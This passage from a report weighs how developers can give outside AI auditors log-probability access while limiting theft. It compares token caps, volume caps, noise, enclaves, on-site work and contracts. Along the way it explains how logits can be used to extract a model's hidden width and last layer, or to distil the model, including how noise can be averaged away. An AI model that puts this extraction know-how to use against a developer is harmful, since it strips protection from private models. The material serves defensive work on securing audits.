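| Queries and answers, including logits | Medium | Low | High |
| Reading internals, such as weights and activations | High | Medium | Medium |
| Changing internals, for example by fine-tuning | Medium | Not rated | High |
| Training data | Not rated | High | Low |
| Servers and other computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Low |

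In the matrix, model theft means obtaining a working copy, either by taking the weights or by distillation. Capability reconstruction means learning enough about how a developer built a model to make a similar one. Hurel and colleagues count queries and answers among the types of access with the lowest overall risk. The high rating for bypassing safeguards is hard to avoid in an audit, since developers often ask auditors to find ways around them.

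The medium rating for theft applies to a single row of the matrix that covers final answers, logits and the model's reasoning, so an auditor who sees only text gets the same rating as one who sees every logit. The report bases the rating on the risk that someone could distil the model through systematic queries, which is possible with text alone. A developer therefore can't use the matrix to judge how much adding log-probabilities to an auditor's existing access would raise the risk.

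The ratings also measure how much a type of access helps an attacker, regardless of how much damage the attack would do. "High" means that the attack would be significantly harder without the access, and "medium" means that the access helps but isn't the main route. By this definition, full output vectors would deserve a high rating for the theft of the last layer because they make it almost effortless, even though the theft would do little damage.

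Hurel and colleagues seem unsure where this attack belongs. When they describe the risks, they cite Carlini and colleagues' paper as an example of capability reconstruction, which they rate low for queries and answers. In the matrix, they cite the same paper to support the medium rating for model theft. Neither category fits well, since the last layer is not a working copy and reveals almost nothing about how the developer trained the model.

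They call their ratings "merely indicative" and admit that some of the threats are hypothetical. Their real examples include alleged distillation through OpenAI's API and a case in which US prosecutors say a former employee stole trade secrets from Google. They give no example of an auditor using logits to steal part of a model.

The closest case involves researchers with far more access than a grey-box auditor. In February 2023, Meta gave approved outside researchers its LLaMA model, including the weights, and the full model soon appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. An auditor who queries a model through an interface never receives the weights, and even leaking all the logits from an audit would not have put LLaMA's weights online.

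## How can auditors get log-probabilities while less can be stolen?

A developer can give an auditor useful log-probabilities without revealing the hidden dimension h or the last layer by returning fewer than h scores for each prompt. This does little to prevent distillation, because a student model learns most from the most likely tokens, but capping the total amount of data helps. For measurements that need full output vectors, the auditor's code can run on the developer's computers and return only totals. The auditor then needs a way to check that the totals are genuine.

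| Safeguard | Effect on theft of the width and last layer | Effect on distillation | Main cost to the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than h scores per prompt | Prevents it | Small | The auditor can't identify the model by its subspace |
| Cap on total data | None at practical levels | Prevents it at large scale | Small |
| Noise in the scores | The width stays visible, the layer becomes less accurate | Probably small | Less reliable estimates for rare answers |
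| Totals only | Prevents it if someone checks the code | Prevents it if each total covers many texts | The auditor can't explore individual scores |
| Contracts and logging | Deter it | Deter it | Less privacy and independence |

### Fewer scores than hidden dimensions

Suppose an auditor gives a model 10,000 multiple-choice questions and receives the log-probabilities of the answer tokens A, B, C and D for each one. The results form a matrix with four rows and 10,000 columns. Its rank, the number of linearly independent columns, is at most 4 because each column has only four entries. Anyone who tried to infer the model's width from this rank would get the same result for a width of 64 as for a width of 8,192, however many questions they asked.

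The limit has to cover everything the auditor learns about a prompt, however many requests they send. An interface that returns log-probabilities for 128 named tokens at a time offers no protection if the auditor can repeat the prompt with a different 128.

A cap set just below the model's own width would also reveal the approximate width it was meant to hide. Carlini and colleagues raise this problem with a similar defence for public APIs, which limits how many logit-bias queries a customer can make about one prompt. A developer can avoid it by setting the cap at the same round number, say 1,000, for every model wider than that.

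They name two other drawbacks. The provider has to record every customer's queries, and because an attacker can spread queries over many accounts, it also has to pool those records, which threatens customers' privacy. Both are easier to manage in an audit, where the developer knows who the auditor is and only has to count one organisation's queries.

### Letting the auditor choose the tokens

A fixed list of tokens is too restrictive for some audits. An auditor who wants the probability of a particular harmful answer needs the score of a different token at each position. These scores belong to a much larger matrix, with a row for every token in the vocabulary and a column for every prompt, and most of its entries are missing. Working out the missing entries is called low-rank matrix completion.

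The second toy model, with tokens A to D and two hidden dimensions, shows when this is possible. Its outputs lie on a plane that a thief wants to identify. If the thief learns only that A has a logit of 1 and B a logit of 2 for some prompt, they can rule out almost no planes, because almost every plane contains a point with those values. If they also learn that C has a logit of 3, they can rule out most planes.

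*A Characterization of Deterministic Sampling Patterns for Low-Rank Matrix Completion* (2015) gives the general rule that a column with r + 1 known entries places one constraint on an r-dimensional subspace. A thief who sees h scores or fewer per prompt therefore gets no constraints on the subspace, whichever tokens they choose and however many prompts they send. The developer can let the auditor pick different tokens for each prompt and still hide the width, as long as no prompt returns more than h scores.

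The protection disappears quickly above that limit. With a hidden dimension of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000, specifying the subspace takes 4,096 × 95,904 numbers, or about 393 million. A thief who gets 4,097 scores per prompt learns one constraint from each, and would need at least that many prompts. With 5,000 scores, each prompt provides up to 904 constraints, so about 435,000 prompts could be enough. Measuring only the hidden dimension would take about 4,100 prompts, each returning scores for the same 4,100 tokens.

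For an auditor who scores supplied texts, the cap would limit how many different next tokens they can score after the same beginning. A cap of 1,000 would rarely restrict an audit, since few audits need to compare that many continuations of one text.

The mathematical result covers typical low-rank matrices, but language models have additional structure. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (2025) finds that matrices combining many beginnings of texts with many continuations are approximately low-rank. A thief might therefore be able to estimate missing scores from the scores for related prompts. Such estimates would probably be more useful for training a student than for counting dimensions exactly, but they are a reason to set the cap well below h.

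### Limiting the volume

Distillation is still possible under a token cap, but it needs far more data than an audit does. The table assumes two bytes per score and a vocabulary of 100,000. Each entry in a top-50 list takes six bytes, because it also has to identify the token.

| Data the auditor receives | Size |
|---|---|
| Scores for A to D on 10,000 questions | 80 kilobytes |
| 4,100 scores for each of 4,100 prompts, enough to measure a width of 4,096 | 34 megabytes |
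| 4,100 full output vectors, enough to recover the last layer up to G | 0.8 gigabytes |
| Top-50 scores for 8,400 answers of 1,000 tokens | 2.5 gigabytes |
| Top-50 scores for 10 billion tokens | 3 terabytes |
| Full output vectors for 10 billion tokens | 2 petabytes |

Anshumann and colleagues trained their smaller student models on 10 billion tokens. A cap of 10 gigabytes would leave plenty of room for a large evaluation with top-50 scores, but would allow less than 1% of the top-50 data for a training run of that size. However, the vectors needed to steal the last layer would fit under the same cap 12 times over.

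Lowering the volume cap doesn't solve this. To hide the model's width by limiting volume alone, the developer would have to cut the auditor off before 34 megabytes of data, which top-50 lists would reach after about 110 answers of 1,000 tokens each. It makes more sense to use the per-prompt cap against theft of the last layer and the volume cap against distillation.

A developer could also slow the connection, which *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) considers as one of several safeguards. At one megabit per second, transferring 3 terabytes would take about nine months, but the 0.8 gigabytes for the last layer would take less than two hours, and the 34 megabytes for the width less than five minutes.

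A cap on the number of bytes returned may not prevent on-policy distillation, in which the teacher returns only one score per token of the student's answer. If each score takes two bytes, a 10-gigabyte cap would still let the auditor score 5 billion tokens. The developer should therefore also cap the number of tokens the interface will score.

### Removing settings that leak scores

The simplest defence Carlini and colleagues consider is to remove logit bias, but they note that customers use it for legitimate purposes, such as controlling the format of an answer or imitating fine-tuning. Replacing logit bias with a list of tokens that the model may not produce would preserve some of these uses and still block the attack. Removing logit bias would affect auditors less than customers, because auditors can get the scores they need directly.

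Another option is to keep both logit bias and log-probabilities but refuse requests that combine them, similar to the restrictions OpenAI and Google introduced in 2024. Auditors also lose little under this restriction. But neither measure helps if the interface returns full output vectors or lets the auditor name as many tokens as they like.

The developer also has to check the remaining settings. Carlini and colleagues warn that someone with unrestricted control over temperature, or over how many of the top tokens the model samples from, could work out logits through a series of queries.

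### Adding noise

Random noise in the logits makes the recovered layer less accurate but hides the model's width poorly, as Khilar found with a toy model whose logits were about 1 in size. The third column below shows how sharply the singular values dropped after the 64th. The last column shows a separate calculation of how similar noise would affect an auditor's estimate of the probability of a 100-token answer.

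| Noise in each score | Width found | Ratio of 64th to 65th singular value | Error in the recovered layer | Typical error in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 64 | 24,800 | 0.000003 | 0.1% |
| 0.001 | 64 | 2,490 | 0.00003 | 1% |
| 0.01 | 64 | 248 | 0.0003 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 64 | 24.6 | 0.003 | A factor of 2.7 |
| 1 | 64 | 2.56 | 0.036 | A factor of 22,000 |

The width can still be recovered because the noise spreads over all the directions in the output, while the model's own variation is concentrated in 64 of them. At the highest noise level, the drop is small but still the largest in the list.

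Noise in the log-probabilities harms the audit more as the answer gets longer. If each log-probability is off by about 0.1, the errors in a sum of 100 partly cancel and leave an error of about 0.1 × √100 = 1. This is an error in the logarithm, so the probability itself is off by a factor of e, or about 2.7. For a four-token answer, the factor would be only 1.2. Noise therefore does the most harm when auditors measure the probability of a rare answer, which is their best reason for needing log-probabilities.

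Noise affects multiple-choice scores less, and moderate noise largely averages out over many questions. Very strong noise also biases the scores. If a question has two options and the model gives the right one a probability of 90%, adding noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each logit lowers the average measured probability to about 84%.

An attacker can average noise away by repeating a query, unless the developer adds the same noise each time a prompt is repeated. Carlini and colleagues used such fixed noise in their tests, and the error in the recovered layer also depended on the amount of noise. Fixed noise also helps auditors check whether a model has changed, because it cancels when they compare scores for the same prompt before and after an update, as long as the developer keeps the noise the same.

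The developer could replace a few scores with wrong values instead of blurring them all. *On Deterministic Sampling Patterns for Robust Low-Rank Matrix Completion* (2017) shows that a rank-r matrix can still be recovered with g corrupted entries per column if at least r + g + 1 entries per column are visible. For a model of width 4,096, corrupting 100 scores per prompt would raise that number only from 4,097 to 4,197. Withholding 100 scores would be better because it wouldn't mislead the auditor.

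### Disguising or redesigning the last layer

Carlini and colleagues also show how to make a model look wider than it is. The developer adds columns to W, perpendicular to the existing ones, and fills the matching entries of the hidden vector with random numbers. The columns are large enough to show up in the singular values but too small to affect the model's predictions much. With this change, GPT-2 Small appeared to have 1,024 dimensions instead of 768.

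If the random numbers change with every query, an attacker can find the real width by sending the same prompt repeatedly and subtracting one output from another. The real part cancels, leaving only variation in the 256 false directions, which the attacker can count and subtract from 1,024. Keeping the random numbers fixed for each prompt would prevent this. Even then, the attacker recovers a subspace that contains the real one, so the disguise protects the width better than it protects the layer. The auditor loses little accuracy but gets a misleading picture of the model, even though their job is to check the developer's claims.

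A more thorough defence changes the architecture so that the last step no longer expands a short vector into a long one. Carlini and colleagues suggest expanding the hidden vector to more entries than the vocabulary has tokens, then applying a non-linear function before calculating the logits. An audit would lose nothing, but with a vocabulary of 100,000, the new last layer would have over 10 billion weights, which they acknowledge is inefficient.

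### Running the auditor's code on the developer's side

The auditor can submit a program that runs on the developer's computers, reads the full output vectors and returns only the result it calculates. For the 10,000-question test, the result might be one number, the average probability of the correct answer. The program could also use every token's score to measure how uncertain the model is, or check whether new outputs still lie in the subspace recorded earlier.

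This prevents theft of the last layer, since 0.8 gigabytes of vectors can't fit into a few totals. The width is harder to protect because it is a single number. A program written to steal it could count 4,096 dimensions and report them as a test score of 40.96%. Limiting the volume of output wouldn't prevent this, so the developer has to read the program or restrict it to approved operations.

Totals can also reveal individual scores if the auditor can request an unlimited number of them. Suppose the probabilities of the correct answers to 100 questions add up to 60.0, and the sum without the last question is 59.1. The last answer must have a probability of 0.9. To prevent this, the developer can limit the number of overlapping totals or add a little noise to each. Noise does much less harm here than in individual scores, because an error of 0.1 percentage points in a final test score rarely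 matters.

The auditor loses flexibility. Auditors often discover problems by looking at unexpected individual results, which a program written in advance may average away. They could first develop the program on an open model, but would still have to wait for approval whenever the real results led them to a new question.

### How the auditor can trust the totals

A developer who runs the auditor's program could run it on a safer model or change the result. An auditor with ordinary text access can detect crude cheating by sampling answers. In the earlier example of a 100-question test with an expected score of 60%, sampling ten answers per question estimates the score with a standard error of about 1.2 points, so the auditor would notice if the developer reported 66%. This check doesn't work for answers too rare to sample, where the auditor has only the developer's figure.

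Secure enclaves offer stronger evidence. An enclave is a protected part of a computer that even the machine's owner can't look into. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how it works. The manufacturer puts secret numbers into the chip. While the enclave runs, the chip encrypts everything in its memory with a temporary key. It also signs a hash (a kind of fingerprint) of the software inside, using a key derived from the secret numbers. Checking this signature and comparing the hash with the expected one is called attestation.

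Trask and colleagues use an enclave to keep the developer's model secret from the auditor and the auditor's questions secret from the developer:

1. One party starts the enclave, usually on a cloud service. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off but no other privilege.
2. Both parties check the hash of the software.
3. The developer uploads the model's weights and the code that runs it, and the auditor uploads the questions and the scoring code.
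4. Each party reviews the other's code. Either can hide sensitive passages, as long as an automatic check confirms that these use only approved functions that can't send data out.
5. When both have approved the code, the enclave runs it and releases the result to the parties they have agreed on.

The hash is useful only if the auditor knows which software produced it. Ideally, anyone can build the software from public source code and get an identical file. The lowest layers of a chip's software are closed-source, so the parties still have to trust the manufacturer, and trust that it won't work with the cloud provider against them.

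### What has been built

In a 2024 trial, the software organisation OpenMined worked with UK AISI and Anthropic to run an evaluation inside an enclave. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports that the evaluation took under two hours once the model and data were in the enclave, and that each party could approve or refuse every computation. But the model was GPT-2 and the biology questions were public, so neither side had secrets to protect. Trask and colleagues add that the test used only five rows of data.

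In their own pilot, Trask and colleagues protected both a proprietary model and private test questions. They ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on an NVIDIA H100 graphics processor in Google's cloud, using questions from the unpublished reserve of AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and from a private set on harmful content in Singapore. They describe this as the first such test to combine one organisation's proprietary frontier-class model with another's closed benchmark. They report that the enclave adds less than 5% in computing overhead, and that legal agreements and code review now take more effort than the hardware.

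The pilot didn't provide every guarantee in the design. Rewriting Gemini's code with only open-source components was too much work, so the outside evaluator, AVERI, accepted some code it couldn't inspect. Outsiders couldn't rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly, because its build process uses private signing keys. Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report, so the company that developed the model and provided the cloud was also part of the system for checking both. That is a weak arrangement if the auditor's main worry is that the developer might cheat. Google also employs many of the people who wrote the paper.

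The pilot is an encouraging but indirect precedent for log-probability access. AVERI's staff decrypted and judged the model's outputs themselves, and the paper reports no test in which code scored full output vectors and released only totals. The model also fit on one processor, while the largest models need many connected machines, which Trask and colleagues name as the next step.

A 2026 proposal, *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, would go further by letting evaluators study a model's internal computations through a standard interface that doesn't reveal the weights. All output would pass through a controlled channel that limits how much an evaluator could extract. According to the proposal, the underlying enclave technology is ready for production. The evaluation interface still has to be built and tested.

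A valid attestation hash shows which software ran in the enclave and can show which weights it loaded, but the auditor also needs to know that customers get the same model. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes hardware that could prove an evaluation used the relevant model without revealing its details. The hardware could also confirm that certain tests took place at regular intervals during training. The enclave trials support part of this idea, but they didn't prove which model customers receive.

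*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) acknowledges a gap between the secure auditing systems that are possible and those in use. This year, a developer can give an auditor totals by running reviewed code without an enclave, but the auditor would then have to rely on the developer's honesty and on spot checks with sampled text.

### Working on the developer's premises

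An older solution is for the auditor to work in the developer's offices on the developer's computers, where the developer can block copying to outside devices. The auditor can explore individual scores freely, which a system that gives only totals doesn't allow, but can take home only approved results.

Developers have recently begun to do this. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have office space and company hardware at Anthropic, and roughly the same access to internal systems as its risk assessment teams. The agreement excludes customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture. The report doesn't mention log-probabilities. But if METR's staff can see full output vectors, only the agreement would stop them from calculating one of the architectural facts it excludes.

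OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November 2026. Apollo Research's part involves a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI as saying that assessors receive some of the resources its own researchers use, which can include source code and saved versions of the model. These would usually reveal the model's hidden dimension without any attack, so withholding log-probabilities from evaluators with this kind of access to hide it would make little sense.

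Auditors who work on-site can still remember numbers they see. On-site work also takes up office space, staff and time, so it suits a few long investigations better than frequent routine tests. Auditors also depend on the developer's equipment and may have to show the developer their confidential questions.

### Why a named auditor is different

An anonymous customer who loses one account can open another, and developers have alleged that distillation involved tens of thousands of fraudulent accounts. An auditor is identifiable, bound by a contract and dependent on its reputation for future work. The developer can screen the auditor's staff, sue the auditor and stop working with it. This doesn't prevent theft, but it makes theft much less worthwhile, especially for information as limited as the last layer.

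To put this difference into practice, Hurel and colleagues recommend giving evaluators only the access that a task requires, recording and reviewing their sessions, and making credentials expire automatically. They also say contracts should require evaluators to destroy data afterwards and forbid them to collect outputs as a distiller would. For an audit with log-probabilities, the destruction clause should also cover anything calculated from them, including the subspace, because an auditor could otherwise delete the log-probabilities and keep what they reveal.

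Recording sessions conflicts with the auditor's need to keep test questions secret, and the EU's code restricts what developers may store without permission. But a developer could enforce the caps without keeping the questions, by storing a hash of each prompt and counting how many scores the system has returned for it. The developer could then spot someone collecting thousands of scores per prompt without learning what the auditor was asking. Tlaie and Farrell also consider logs that nobody can alter, which would protect both sides in a dispute.

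Other contractual safeguards reduce the auditor's independence. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI feared that embedded evaluators could take secrets to rivals. Measures under discussion included having company employees observe the evaluators at work and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. METR, one of the most experienced evaluators, now has agreements with both companies. Such a ban would exclude METR if it applied to whole organisations, but would only require separate teams if it applied to individuals.

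Confidentiality clauses can also restrict what the public learns. Reuters saw a contract that can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Under such a clause, a developer might object to publishing a model's probability of giving a harmful answer on the grounds that it comes from confidential scores. Anthropic's agreement with METR is better on this point because Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions but can't veto findings, and METR can dispute a redaction publicly. An agreement on log-probabilities could avoid most arguments by stating in advance that test results are publishable and that the model's width and last layer are not.

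### When the auditor is compromised or conflicted

A trustworthy auditor can still lose control of its access. Hurel and colleagues describe how attackers in 2025 stole the digital tokens that connected Salesloft's Drift chatbot to its customers' Salesforce systems. The tokens gave the attackers the access that customers had granted to a provider they trusted, and the attackers used it to copy large volumes of data. Separately, a contractor working for Anthropic left a folder of fine-tuning guidance open to anyone, though there is no evidence that anyone misused it. Neither company was auditing a model, but an auditor's credentials and stored scores could leak in the same way.

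Conflicts of interest are harder to detect, because nobody needs to break a rule. Anthropic named Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and is paying for the work, although the two companies already run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators argued against such arrangements in an open letter, saying that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. They mainly worry that the evaluator might be too lenient. An evaluator with commercial ties to a rival developer could instead profit from what it learned.

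Contracts offer little protection against stolen passwords or leaks by conflicted auditors. A thief isn't bound by the auditor's contract, and a developer may never find out that an auditor told someone else a model's width. Limits built into the interface apply to whoever is logged in. If the system returns at most 1,000 scores per prompt and stops after 10 gigabytes, a thief with the auditor's password can't measure a width of 4,096 or collect enough scores for large-scale distillation.
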